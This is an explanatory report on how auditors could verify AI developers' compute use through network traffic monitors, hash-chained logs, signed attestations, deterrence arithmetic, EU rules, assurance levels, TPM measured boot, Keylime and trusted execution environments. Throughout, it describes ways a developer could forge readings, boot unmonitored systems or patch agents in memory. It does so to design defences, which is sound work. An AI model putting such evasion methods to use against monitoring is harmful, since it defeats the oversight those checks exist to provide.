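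Monitoring equipment should also report on its own condition, because an auditor who has lost a traffic counter has nothing left to measure, whereas inspectors who return can at least measure the uranium they find. The IAEA collects such "state of health" data from its instruments to notice failures or tampering early. If someone has compromised a security-critical part of an instrument, the agency cannot use that instrument's data as independent measurements.

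The set of links can change between readings too. A technician might add a cable the day after an auditor counts them. Banning all changes is impractical because operators of large clusters often have to replace failed chips and network equipment. The prover should instead record each change and attest that there were no others. O'Gara and colleagues warn that without knowledge of a cluster's configuration, a developer could report its activities selectively. No single component can supply that knowledge, because a server's main processor may detect only its own connections, and network cards and switches detect only the devices attached directly to them.

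### Records that nobody can rewrite unnoticed

An accurate reading is of little use if the prover can change it later. Sequence numbers and hash chains make such changes detectable. The agent numbers each entry and adds the previous entry's hash before hashing the new one. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Time | Total bytes sent | Previous hash | New hash |
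|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 12:00:00 | 5,000,000,000 | 7c1e | a4f1 |
| 102 | 12:00:15 | 5,000,150,000 | a4f1 | 09bd |
| 103 | 12:00:30 | 35,000,150,000 | 09bd | e352 |
| 104 | 12:00:45 | 35,000,300,000 | e352 | 51c8 |

Entry 102 shows 10 kB/s, which is normal for text inference. Entry 103 shows 2 GB/s, and the prover wants to hide it. Deleting the entry leaves a gap in the numbering. Lowering its total changes its hash, which then no longer matches the "previous hash" in entry 104.

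The prover could instead recalculate every entry from 103 onward, and the new chain would be consistent. The auditor can detect this only if it already holds a hash from the original chain, such as 51c8. A full hash from SHA-256, a widely used hash function, is 32 bytes. Sending one to the auditor after every reading would take about 184 kB a day for each log. The prover can rewrite an entry undetected until the auditor receives a hash that covers it.

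A prover might also keep two logs, one real and one invented, and hand over hashes only from the invented one. If a device signs the entries, a counter inside it that can only go up could prevent it from signing two different entries with the same number. O'Gara and colleagues list such "monotonic counters" among the possible building blocks for verification. They caution that existing counters were designed against different threats and need rigorous testing before they are used this way, because using them for verification would make them a much more attractive target.

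## What is the developer's unverified word worth?

A trust-based attestation means that a person or company will suffer harm if the export turns out to be false, but it adds no measurement to the export. Its value to an auditor depends on how likely a lie is to be discovered and how serious the consequences would be for the liar.

### What the statement should contain

An attestation for a cluster of moderate size might read like this invented example:

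> From 1 to 31 October 2026, the 50 nodes in Annex A had the 212 links in Annex B and no others. The monitoring agent read every link every 15 seconds, except on node 17 between 02:10 and 03:25 on 14 October, when its operating system failed. Nobody altered the readings between the network cards and the report. We will keep the original logs for three years. Signed, Jane Doe, head of infrastructure.

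An inspector who finds a 213th link has proved this statement false. A vaguer statement, such as "we kept to the agreed limit", would let the company argue about what counted as a link. Because the company admitted the gap, the auditor also knows to ask for the network card's own totals from before and after the failure.

The signatory should be someone in a position to know whether the statement is true. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, US export rules require an exporter who sees warning signs in a sale to inquire, and exporters may not "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information. A similar rule for compute would stop a developer from choosing a signatory who has never seen the network plan. It would also limit the protection offered by a phrase like "to the best of my knowledge".

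### When cheating does not pay

Shavit's covert adversary comes from cryptography. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007) studied parties who compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. Most earlier protocols assumed either that everyone would follow the steps or that a cheater might do anything, and protecting against such a cheater was inefficient. Aumann and Lindell thought many businesses and governments fall in between, because they are willing to cheat but not if they are likely to be caught and embarrassed.

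Their definition guarantees a minimum probability, called the deterrence factor, that the honest party will detect an attempt to cheat. In their basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the computation, and the other opens one at random to check it. A party that tampers with one copy has a 1 in 2 chance of getting caught. If it prepares ten copies and the other party opens nine, the chance rises to 9 in 10.

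Aumann and Lindell mention that a cheater may weigh this risk against the benefit, but their definition leaves the weighing to the cheater. It is ordinary expected-value arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance of detection, *K* the cost of being caught, and *G* the gain from cheating. If the cheater keeps the gain even when caught, cheating does not pay when

*p* × *K* > *G*.

If detection comes early enough to cancel the gain, the cheater profits only when nobody notices. The condition is then *p* × *K* > (1 − *p*) × *G*, which is the same as *p* > *G* / (*G* + *K*).

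The table applies both versions to invented cases. The company has a yearly turnover of €20 billion and faces the highest fine that the EU's AI Act allows for a provider of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives that maximum as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The state's figures are in arbitrary units.

| Case | Gain | Cost if caught | Detection chance needed if the gain is kept | Detection chance needed if the gain is lost |
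|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company hides a small training run | €150 million | €600 million | 25% | 20% |
| Company hides a large run | €900 million | €600 million | No chance is high enough | 60% |
| Company hides a large run and would also lose €1.2 billion in business | €900 million | €1,800 million | 50% | 33% |
| State seeks a lasting lead over a rival | 100 | 50 | No chance is high enough | 67% |

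A fine capped at 3% of turnover cannot by itself deter a company that expects to gain more than that and keep it. Losing customers may matter more than the fine, and a regulator could take away part of the gain by banning use of the illegally trained model.

A state faces no such regulator. Only the response of other states can deter it, such as sanctions or a resumption of their own training, and it may consider a decisive lead worth those consequences. Rivals then have to detect the training early enough to catch up. A report every six months could easily arrive after the training run has ended.

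The trust-based protocol lacks the check that catches the cheater in Aumann and Lindell's protocol. The auditor of a bare self-report only compares the reported numbers with the limit, so the protocol itself has no chance of detecting a competent forger, and any deterrence has to come from outside it.

Repeated reporting can help if there is a real outside risk of detection. A developer that lies every quarter, with an independent 10% chance of detection each time, has a 72% chance of being caught within three years (1 − 0.9¹²). But if the same forged log passes the same check every quarter, the chances are not independent, and lying for three years may be little riskier than lying for one quarter.

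### What makes a lie riskier

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". "Incorrect" closely matches a false integrity claim, and "incomplete" a false coverage claim. The rule covers negligence as well as intent. This matters because a developer with a false export would probably call it a mistake, and sometimes it would be one, as with misread InfiniBand counters.

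The Commission does not automatically impose the highest fine, however. It must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and it must hear the provider first. The EU's Court of Justice can then reduce or cancel the fine. A voluntary statement to a private auditor would probably fall outside the article, so the contract between the developer and the auditor would have to set the penalty.

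Penalties also require proof that outsiders will accept. In the original covert model, an honest party who catches the other cheating cannot prove it to a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters*, a follow-up to Aumann and Lindell's work, adds a certificate that the honest party can publish and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. The paper argues that fear of public humiliation or legal consequences would make even a small deterrence factor sufficient. A signed attestation proves what the developer claimed, but the auditor still needs separate evidence that the claim was false.

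Employees are one source of such evidence. The United Nations brief lists whistleblower protections among four ways to verify developers' claims, alongside audits, software and hardware. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also proposes bounties for people who disclose unaccounted compute, but only in the most demanding kind of audit. The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know about a hidden run. If 50 employees know and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With five employees, it is under 10%. One engineer can falsify a traffic counter, so the developer's main risk of being reported comes from the larger team that trains and uses the model.

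Auditors can also compare the statement with documents the company produced for other reasons. Invoices for 400 network ports, for example, would be hard to reconcile with a list of 212 links. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes a similar check for chip sales. Exporters would file a standard form attesting that they had screened each customer, and a government platform would automatically compare the forms with licenses and shipping records to find missing forms. But the paper rates checks of export documents as low in effectiveness, because sellers can forge them and hide behind obscure corporate structures.

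A later inspection can expose what the documents conceal if the inspectors test what they see. A 2026 US indictment accuses three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the scheme involved staging non-working replica servers for an inspection after the real ones had left for China, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The replicas allegedly carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, so an inspector who checked only those would have confirmed the false record.

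*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from MIRI, suggests that the US and China could inspect each other's sites at random or on suspicion. Inspections on suspicion may be politically difficult. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows them, but *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, points out that no state has ever requested one.

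### How existing rules use self-reports

Financial auditors routinely ask for statements they cannot fully check. International Standard on Auditing 580 requires them to obtain written representations from a company's management, but does not allow them to treat these as sufficient evidence on their own. They also test transactions, confirm balances with banks and inspect inventory. A compute auditor who receives an attested dashboard and only compares it with a threshold is relying on the developer's representation without doing equivalent tests.

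The EU's rules on training compute come closer to pure self-reporting. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as a potential systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the provider may estimate the total from the hardware or the model's architecture. It must keep records of its method, and the estimate must be accurate to within 30%. On a plain reading, a provider could therefore estimate a run of 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations at 0.98 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold, without breaking the accuracy rule.

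*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, suggests testing declared totals by checking whether different measurements agree. For example, the Llama model with 405 billion parameters was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the total is 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If its 16,384 GPUs each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run would have lasted about 67 days. At one kilowatt per GPU, it would have used about 26 million kilowatt-hours. The technical documentation that the Act requires, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, includes the number of operations, the training time and the energy consumption, so a regulator can check whether the three figures are consistent.

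A developer can invent three figures that fit, and comparing them won't reveal a run that the developer left out. Erben and colleagues turn to whistleblower protection and the monitoring of large clusters for undeclared runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds the same dependence on self-reported figures in the EU, in a US executive order that the government revoked in January 2025, and in the UK's voluntary arrangements. None of them created an independent technical check.

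Compute provisioning audits would put a second company between the developer and the regulator. In the version that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes, a cloud provider collects its allocation logs and billing records, and then calculates for each customer:

operations = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips.

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40% of that peak. The total is about 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations. If the provider reports 30% utilization, the total falls to 7.8 × 10²³, which could bring it below a limit of 10²⁴. Utilization is the easiest of the four numbers to misreport. The proposal allows a default value when the provider cannot measure it, and a regulator could require that default for everyone. The provider also compares its totals with the chip-hours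 it billed, which are harder to falsify because the customer was invoiced for them.

The proposal rates these audits as medium in effectiveness and calls them novel, since no export-control regime uses them yet. Customers could stay under a limit by spreading their work over several cloud providers, so the providers would need to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. The audits measure how much computation a customer bought but don't show whether the customer used it for training.

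When a developer owns its data center, no outside provider bills it, and the developer would compile the allocation logs itself. The records then lose their main advantage, independence from the developer. An auditor could still use electricity bills and chip purchases, but these give only a rough upper bound on how much computation the chips did.

### Where self-attestation stands among assurance levels

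Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The levels describe audits of a whole company's safety and security practices, including its use of compute. Audits at the two lower levels can find mistakes but are less likely to find fraud, while those at the two higher levels are meant to detect deliberate deception.

| Level | Evidence about compute | What it can still miss | Estimated cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
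|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Written representations and attestations about training | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Available |
| AAL-2, moderate | Compute allocation records, samples of training logs | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Continuous monitoring, compute accounts with cryptographic records | Compromised monitoring equipment or chip supply chains | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
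| AAL-4, very high | Hardware attestation, destructive tests of sample hardware, unannounced inspections | Entirely new evasion techniques | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed large investments soon after January 2026, and the cost estimates are very uncertain. An AAL-1 audit typically lasts a few weeks, while AAL-3 needs an engagement of several years.

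A trust-based attestation of traffic limits belongs at AAL-1. Sharing allocation records would supply some of the evidence for AAL-2, but auditors at that level still assume the developer is not actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They acknowledge that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about compute use on trust. So even a developer that met the near-term goal could hide a training run.

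Hardware attestation first appears at AAL-4, as one part of a much larger effort. Several audit teams with no shared dependencies also check one another's work, and hired attackers try to defeat the verification tools. A developer therefore can't reach AAL-4 just by adding a TPM signature to its traffic report.

### Should verification start with voluntary reports?

The practical case for starting this way is strong. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that simple monitors and limiters would take a couple of person-weeks of engineering and no capital expense. Traffic volumes contain no personal data, although they might reveal something about the models a company runs. Companies could begin reporting voluntarily, and a regulator could later require the reports and have outsiders check them.

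The alternatives will take longer. According to the United Nations brief, sophisticated on-chip verification is expected to need a few years before it covers enough of the world's compute, so a step-by-step approach would have to begin with other techniques, such as self-reports or cryptographic audit trails. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that custom verification chips will take six to ten years to develop, and that a deployable proof of concept of their own method, which would prove facts about a training run without revealing the model, will take about three.

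Early reports also change the developer's legal position, because hiding a run would then mean signing a false monthly statement rather than just saying nothing. A former employee or a court can compare that statement with the facts years later. Routine reporting would also reveal honest errors, such as miscounted links, before anyone has to decide whether they are violations.

The objection is that self-reports fail where the stakes are highest. A monitor that its owner can easily spoof deters a company only if it has more to lose from exposure than to gain from cheating, and the gain grows with the model's importance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that without technical verification, agreements on technologies like this one are merely declaratory. They contrast the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which have inspectors, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has had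 no verification regime since it came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a large biological weapons program. Brundage and colleagues expect that a very skeptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 in very high-stakes situations.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a more encouraging case. States have reported under it since 1987, and atmospheric science provides independent evidence. This suggests that self-reports can support an agreement between states if something else would expose a large lie. There is no comparable independent record of a GPU's work, so the other evidence would have to come from employees, intelligence services, inspections or separate measuring devices.

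Voluntary reporting is therefore a reasonable start within one country, where courts can punish a false statement and employees can report it. Between rivals, it is useful mainly as practice. In either setting, whether anyone can strengthen the scheme later depends on which records the first version preserves. If the developer sends only screenshots of a dashboard, a later inspector will have nothing to test. Preserving the original logs, and giving the auditor their hashes at the time, would let the inspector check the early reports against evidence that emerges later.

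## How does a TPM show the auditor which monitoring software is running?

A TPM lets an auditor independently check one part of the developer's statement, that a node started the monitoring agent the auditor supplied. Software on the node hashes each program before running it and passes the hash to the TPM. The TPM stores the hashes in a form that nobody can edit afterwards, and signs a summary of them when the auditor asks.

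A TPM holds some keys and registers, executes a fixed set of commands, and cannot read the machine's disk or network traffic. The IETF notes in its RATS architecture that a TPM does not collect information about the machine, so another component has to supply it. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, publishes the specification, the *TPM 2.0 Library*. It became an international standard in 2015, and the group last revised it in March 2026.

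### The keys

Each TPM has an endorsement key (EK), its permanent identity. Manufacturers burn a unique secret key into each chip, according to wolfSSL's *wolfTPM Manual*, and they normally issue a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate is evidence that a genuine TPM from that manufacturer holds the secret key, but it contains no information about the machine's software.

The TPM signs its reports with a different key, the attestation key (AK), which it generates internally and never releases. An AK is "restricted", which means the TPM uses it only to sign its own reports. Without this restriction, the prover could write a false report, hash it, and have the TPM sign the hash. For the same reason, *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay) requires the AK to be separate from the key that identifies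 the device, since an identity key has to sign whatever value a verifier sends.

Anyone can generate a key in ordinary software and call it an AK. The auditor therefore has to establish that the AK is inside a genuine TPM, and TPM 2.0 has a procedure for this:

1. The node sends the auditor its EK certificate and the public half of its AK.
2. The auditor checks the certificate, then encrypts a random secret with the EK's public key. The encrypted package identifies the AK by its hash.
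3. The TPM decrypts the package, and releases the secret only if it holds that AK.
4. The node returns the secret, and the auditor records that the AK belongs to that TPM.

Fedorkow and colleagues describe a simpler route in their guide for routers, switches and similar equipment. The manufacturer installs an attestation key (AK) at the factory, with a certificate that includes the device's serial number. Owners can also install their own AKs, which suits a company checking its own equipment. In an audit of compute use, however, the owner is the prover, so the auditor should accept only keys it can trace to the manufacturer.

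### Registers that only accumulate

A TPM has between eight and 24 platform configuration registers (PCRs), each large enough to hold one hash. The registers that record the boot process return to a fixed starting value, normally zero, when the machine restarts. After that, no command can write a chosen value into them. Software can only "extend" a register:

new value = *H*(old value ‖ *m*)

Here *m* is the hash of the component that is about to run, ‖ joins two strings end to end, and *H* is a hash function. With SHA-256, the old value and *m* are 32 bytes each, so the TPM hashes 64 bytes and puts the 32-byte result back into the register. One register can therefore summarise thousands of measurements. This resembles the hash chain for traffic readings, except that the TPM keeps the latest value where the prover cannot overwrite it.

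The older TPM 1.2 supports only SHA-1, for which researchers have found different inputs with the same hash. A prover who could create two programs with the same hash could swap one for the other without changing the register. Fedorkow and colleagues recommend TPM 2.0 for this reason.

### From power-on to the agent

In a measured boot, each piece of software measures the next one before handing over control, by hashing it and extending a register with the result. The firmware measures the boot loader, which finds and starts the operating system. The boot loader measures the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel measures the programs it starts, including the monitoring agent.

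An altered agent cannot stop the kernel from recording its hash, because the kernel does so before the agent runs. An altered kernel could record a false hash for the agent, but the boot loader has already recorded the kernel's own hash. Each program in this chain is measured by the one before it, except the first code that runs, which nothing has measured. This code is a root of trust, and Fedorkow and colleagues stress that neither the TPM nor its supplier can guarantee that the code is sound.

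By convention, different registers hold different parts of the chain. The last column shows who could tell the auditor what to expect.

| Registers | What goes into them | Likely source of the expected hash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Built-in firmware and its settings | Server maker |
| 2 and 3 | Startup code for add-in cards, and its settings | Card maker |
| 4 and 5 | Boot loader and its settings | Linux distributor |
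| 7 | Keys and settings for checking the boot loader | Server maker and prover |
| 8 and 9 | Whatever the boot loader measures, such as the kernel | Linux distributor, or the prover if it builds its own kernel |
| 10 | Programs and files that the running system measures | Auditor for the agent, various suppliers for the rest |

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the kernel, maintains register 10. According to *IMA and EVM Concepts*, the first entry in IMA's log is the "boot aggregate", a hash of registers 0 to 9, which ties everything that follows to the way the machine booted. When a file covered by IMA's policy is first opened or run, IMA hashes it, adds the hash to the log and extends register 10. An unchanged file gets no new entry when it runs again.

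The auditor has to specify the IMA policy as well as the agent, and the policy has to cover settings files and scripts, not just programs. An approved agent with an altered settings file might monitor the wrong network port. The Python interpreter has the same hash whichever script it runs, so its hash doesn't show which script is running.

### One changed byte

The effect of a change is easy to follow with a toy hash function that works on two-digit numbers. To extend the register, the function joins the old value and the new measurement into a four-digit number, multiplies it by 7, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder.

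Suppose register 10 receives three measurements: the boot aggregate (41), the system program that starts services (73), and the monitoring agent (58). The prover then changes one byte in the agent so that it understates traffic. The file's hash changes from 58 to 19.

| Step | Measurement | Register, approved agent | Register, altered agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | None | 00 | 00 |
| Boot aggregate | 41 | 93 | 93 |
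| Service program | 73 | 39 | 39 |
| Agent | 58 if approved, 19 if altered | 61 | 79 |

In the last step, 3958 × 7 leaves a remainder of 61 and 3919 × 7 leaves 79. The register's final value also depends on the order of measurements. If the approved agent started before the service program, the register would end at 95.

A TPM needs a cryptographic function because a prover could cheat the toy one. If the register holds 79, the prover can work backwards and find that extending it with an invented measurement of 35 gives 61, the approved value. With SHA-256, finding a measurement that produces a chosen result is computationally infeasible. Changing one byte of a file also changes about half the bits of its SHA-256 hash, so small edits are as easy to detect as large ones.

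### The quote and the log

The auditor collects the evidence in a short exchange:

1. The auditor sends a nonce and says which registers it wants.
2. The TPM puts the register values and the nonce into a data structure called a quote, and signs it with the AK.
3. The node sends the quote together with its event log, the list of everything that went into the registers.
4. The auditor checks the signature and the nonce. It then replays the log, extending an imaginary register with each entry in order, and compares the result with the quote.
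5. If the two agree, the auditor compares each hash in the log with its reference value, the hash it expects for that component.

The log doesn't need its own signature because the auditor can replay it and compare the result with the value the TPM signed. In the toy example, a prover with the altered agent can send an accurate log (41, 73, 19), which replays to the signed value of 79, but 19 is not the agent's reference value. The prover can also send a false log (41, 73, 58), which has the right hash for the agent but replays to 61 instead of 79. Leaving out an entry also makes the replayed value differ from the signed one.

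A quote covers everything IMA has measured since the last restart, so if the prover ran an unapproved program on Tuesday night, the program's hash is still in the register on Wednesday. However, the quote does not show when the agent started.

A restart clears this history. The prover could boot a different operating system overnight, train a model with no agent running, and boot the approved system again before the next request, and nothing would look wrong in the new quote's measurements. But TPM 2.0 quotes also include a count of the chip's resets, so the auditor can tell that the machine restarted. If the count is 12 in Monday's quote and 14 in Tuesday's, but the prover's records show only one restart, the prover has to explain the other one.

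Linux can also start a new kernel without a full restart, a procedure called kexec. The registers then keep their old values, so the auditor needs the log from before the switch as well as after it. *IMA and EVM Concepts* warns that entries can be lost between loading the new kernel and starting it. An honest prover's log may then not match its quote.

### Where the expected values come from

In the IETF's architecture, the node is the Attester, and the auditor is both Verifier and Relying Party. The TPM's manufacturer is an Endorser because it vouches for the chip with a certificate. Whoever supplies an expected hash is a Reference Value Provider.

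The auditor fills this last role itself for the agent, since it supplied the program. It can get other values from server makers and Linux distributors. An IETF working group has drafted a common format for these values, most recently in March 2026 (IETF, *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*).

The developer's own software is harder to check because only the developer can say what its hashes should be. A large AI developer may run a modified kernel, its own drivers and many internal tools. A matching hash would show that a program had not changed since the developer declared it, but not whether the program interferes with the traffic counters. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) makes the same point about cloud companies, arguing that a hash becomes meaningful only when it is tied to something real, such as an audit of the code. An auditor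 could inspect the source code of the programs that run with administrator rights, or supply a complete system image in which few programs have those rights.

The event log is sensitive because it lists the software on the node, and an attacker can use version numbers to look for known weaknesses. In what the IETF calls the passport model, a separate verifier examines the evidence and gives the node a signed result to show to others. A laboratory that both the developer and the auditor trust could be the verifier, and the auditor would then learn only whether each node had passed.

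The prover also needs assurance about the agent, a program from a regulator, or even a rival state, that will run on the prover's most valuable machines. Its engineers can read the published source code, but they install a compiled version. That version is hard to check against the source because two compilations of the same code often differ, as the tools insert details such as the time and the folder name.

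With a reproducible build, the same source and tools always produce identical bytes. The prover can compile the published source on its own computers, hash the result, and compare the hash with the auditor's reference value. If they match, the agent that passes attestation was built from the source the prover has read. Both sides still have to trust the compiler and other build tools.

The Trusted Computing Group suggests publishing the compiled programs too, using a transparency log, a public record whose past entries nobody can change. This would stop an auditor from quietly giving one developer a special version.

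A program with an approved hash can still have bugs. For example, an agent that counted InfiniBand's four-byte units as single bytes would pass every check while reporting a quarter of the traffic. Fedorkow and colleagues leave it to the device's owner to decide whether an authentic package is the right one for the job.

### Keylime and Google's machine checks

Keylime is open-source software that uses TPMs to check machines, and both Red Hat and SUSE, which sell Linux to businesses, document it. A Keylime agent on each node, separate from any traffic monitor, sends quotes and logs. A registrar stores the nodes' public keys, and a verifier checks each node when it enrolls and periodically afterwards. In a compute audit, the auditor would run the registrar and the verifier.

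Red Hat's *Deploying Keylime for runtime monitoring* includes a sample log of a failed check. In it, 781 entries are good, but a script called bad-script.sh is not on the list of approved files. The failed quote arrived two seconds after the last successful check. Keylime then marked the node as failed and stopped polling it, so an auditor would need to investigate promptly to keep track of what the machine is running.

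Legitimate updates to the firmware, the boot loader or the kernel also change the register values, so Keylime's documentation calls fixed values fragile. It recommends checking the entries in the boot log against a policy instead. Somebody still has to approve the new hashes after each update, and in an audit the prover can't do this alone.

The TPM should also be physical. A virtual machine may have a virtual TPM, which is software on the host computer, and Red Hat's *Ensuring system integrity with Keylime* warns that the results then depend on the integrity of that host. A virtual TPM therefore adds little to the prover's word if the prover runs the host, and the auditor is relying on the cloud company if the prover rents from one.

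Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (May 2024) describes a similar check on the company's own data center machines. Each machine has a signed policy that lists its security components, their identities, and their expected measurements. A serial number in the policy lets Google revoke old versions, so nobody can substitute a policy that accepts outdated software. Before the job scheduler gives a machine work, it sends nonces, collects signed measurements, and compares them with the policy.

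A machine that fails gets no customer jobs until it passes. Google attributes most failures to bugs in software updates and automatically halts an update when failures rise. A compute auditor should expect similar false alarms and would need a way to tell a faulty update from tampering.

Google's arrangement shows that attestation works on a large fleet, but Google writes the policy and owns the machines. An auditor would have to approve the policy, and could not withhold work from a machine that failed attestation. The Trusted Computing Group considers the power to withhold work essential, and argues that attestations have no effect on security if they only go into a log that nobody checks. The closest an auditor could come is to require the prover to disconnect any machine that fails, or else treat that machine's traffic as unverified.

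### Tying the readings to the machine

A valid quote shows that the approved agent started. The auditor still has to check that the traffic readings come from that agent, since the prover could run it and send made-up readings from another program.

One method is to create the agent's signing key inside the TPM so that it can be used only while chosen registers hold agreed values. If the prover boots an altered kernel, the register values change and the key stops working. The TPM can use its AK to certify that the signing key carries this condition, and the auditor then records the signing key's public half. With one signed reading every 15 seconds, the TPM would produce 5,760 signatures a day.

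The condition can cover registers 0 to 9, which are fairly predictable, but register 10 is hard to include because its final value depends on the order of measurements. That order changes from one boot to the next, since an operating system starts many programs at slightly different moments. A signature therefore shows that the machine booted the approved kernel, but not that the agent requested the signature. Another program with administrator rights could get the TPM to sign false readings.

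IMA can narrow this gap. Besides recording files, it has an "appraisal" mode that blocks any covered file without a valid signature. If the approved kernel enforces this mode, and only the auditor can sign programs that run with administrator rights, the prover can't simply start a forging program. However, the prover's engineers then need the auditor's signature for every new administrative tool.

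Keylime can also deliver a key from outside the node. It sends the node an encrypted file and, according to Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for runtime monitoring*, decrypts it only if the node satisfies both the TPM policy and the list of approved files. An auditor could deliver a signing key this way after each restart. Unlike a register condition, this check includes the agent's own hash. But the agent then holds the key in ordinary memory, where an administrator may be able to copy it. A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent such copying.

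The auditor can also link readings to a quote without another key. The nonce field holds 32 bytes, enough for a SHA-256 hash. The node could hash the auditor's nonce together with the newest entry in its traffic log and request a quote with the result in the nonce field. The prover could not then rewrite earlier readings without contradicting the quote, although those readings might have been false from the start.

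### What a valid quote leaves open

Even if the chip is genuine and nobody has relayed its answers from another machine, the registers describe files only as they were when the system loaded them. *IMA and EVM Concepts* states that IMA will not detect an attack that modifies memory afterwards. Suppose an engineer exploits a flaw in the approved kernel and changes the running agent so that it divides each byte count by 3,000. The file on disk stays the same, so IMA records nothing new, and every later quote remains valid, however often the auditor requests one. Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous memory checking out of their procedure because it makes the problem considerably larger.

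An intact agent may also receive false numbers. If the IMA policy covers drivers, an altered network driver will appear in the log, and the auditor can reject it. This check may not catch altered firmware inside the network card, because that firmware runs on the card's own processor. Register 2 covers startup code that the server's main processor runs for the card, which may not be the code that counts bytes.

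Google's machines address this by giving some cards a separate root of trust. One component measures what started on the main processor, another measures what started on a programmable network card, and the policy lists both. An auditor could require the same of network cards, and could also require attestation from switches, since Fedorkow and colleagues wrote their procedure for such equipment. To go unnoticed, a false count at one end of a cable would then have to match an attested count at the other.

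None of these checks measures the traffic figure itself. Linux presents its traffic counters as files in two folders, /proc and /sys, and the sample policy in Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* excludes both from IMA's measurements. Measuring them wouldn't help, because a live counter has no expected hash to compare against. Attestation can show that the programs handling a number are the expected ones, and the auditor has to infer from this that the number is right.

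A quote also covers only the machine that produced it. If 50 nodes have enrolled and 49 send quotes, the auditor can see that one is missing, and can set a deadline after which the missing quote counts as a violation. But the auditor wouldn't expect a quote from a 51st node that never enrolled, and the other nodes' TPMs can't detect it. Google generates its policies from an inventory of its own hardware, but an auditor would normally get that inventory from the prover.

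## What does a trusted execution environment add?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the monitoring agent while it is running. A TPM can only record which agent started, so an administrator could later change the agent in memory or copy its signing key. In a TEE, the processor denies the administrator access to that memory. Once the agent has a traffic reading, the prover can't alter it without the auditor noticing. But the readings come from network cards and drivers that are normally outside the TEE.

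### How a processor locks out the machine's owner

The operating system of an ordinary server can read and change the memory of every program it runs. Many servers also have a hypervisor, which runs virtual machines (VMs) that behave like separate computers, and it can do the same to the memory of each VM. Whoever administers the operating system or the hypervisor can therefore interfere with everything that runs on it.

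A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects part of the memory from the hypervisor and the administrator. The processor encrypts this memory with a key that stays inside the chip, and checks every attempt to access the memory. A hypervisor that tries to read it gets scrambled data or an error. The administrator can still switch the machine off, or deny the protected program processor time or a network connection. A TEE can therefore stop a prover from changing reports, but not from withholding them.

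The main kinds differ in how much they protect.

| Technology | What it protects | Consequence for a monitoring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program, called an enclave | Little code for the auditor to approve, but the operating system outside handles all input and output |
| Intel TDX | A whole VM | An ordinary agent can run with few changes, but the auditor must also approve the VM's own operating system |
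| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole VM | The same as for TDX |
| NVIDIA GPU confidential computing | Code and data on the GPU | Protects the AI workload, and depends on a protected VM on the main processor |

A GPU TEE has to work with a protected VM because the main processor sends the GPU its work. Intel (2026) states that a GPU on its own is not a complete TEE. The VM and the GPU exchange keys and encrypt the data that passes between them, so the host can relay the data but not read it.

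### What the signed report contains

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes tests of TDX with NVIDIA H100 GPUs on Google's cloud. Four parts of the TDX report matter most to a verifier:

- a hash of the VM's initial contents, usually its firmware;
- four registers that record what loads after that, much as a TPM's registers do;
- a hash of Intel's TDX module, which enforces the isolation;
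- a 64-byte field that the VM can fill with any value.

A TPM quote covers the host's software from the firmware up, but a TDX report leaves out the host's operating system and hypervisor, because the isolation is supposed to hold even if they are hostile. This is convenient for an audit because the prover can keep its host software secret and update it without changing any hash that the auditor checks.

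The auditor still needs reference values for the VM. CENSUS built a test image from a standard Ubuntu release, calculated the expected register values, and compared them with a live report. One register matched exactly, but another was harder to predict because it depends on events during startup. A Google tool reproduced the hash of the VM's firmware, although part of the firmware's source code is not open to inspection.

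The VM cannot sign its own report, so it passes the report to the quoting enclave, a separate Intel program on the same machine, which signs it with a key that Intel has certified. CENSUS points out that Intel holds the private key behind these certificates and could use it to certify other signing keys. A verifier that does not trust Intel, such as a rival government, therefore gains little from this signature.

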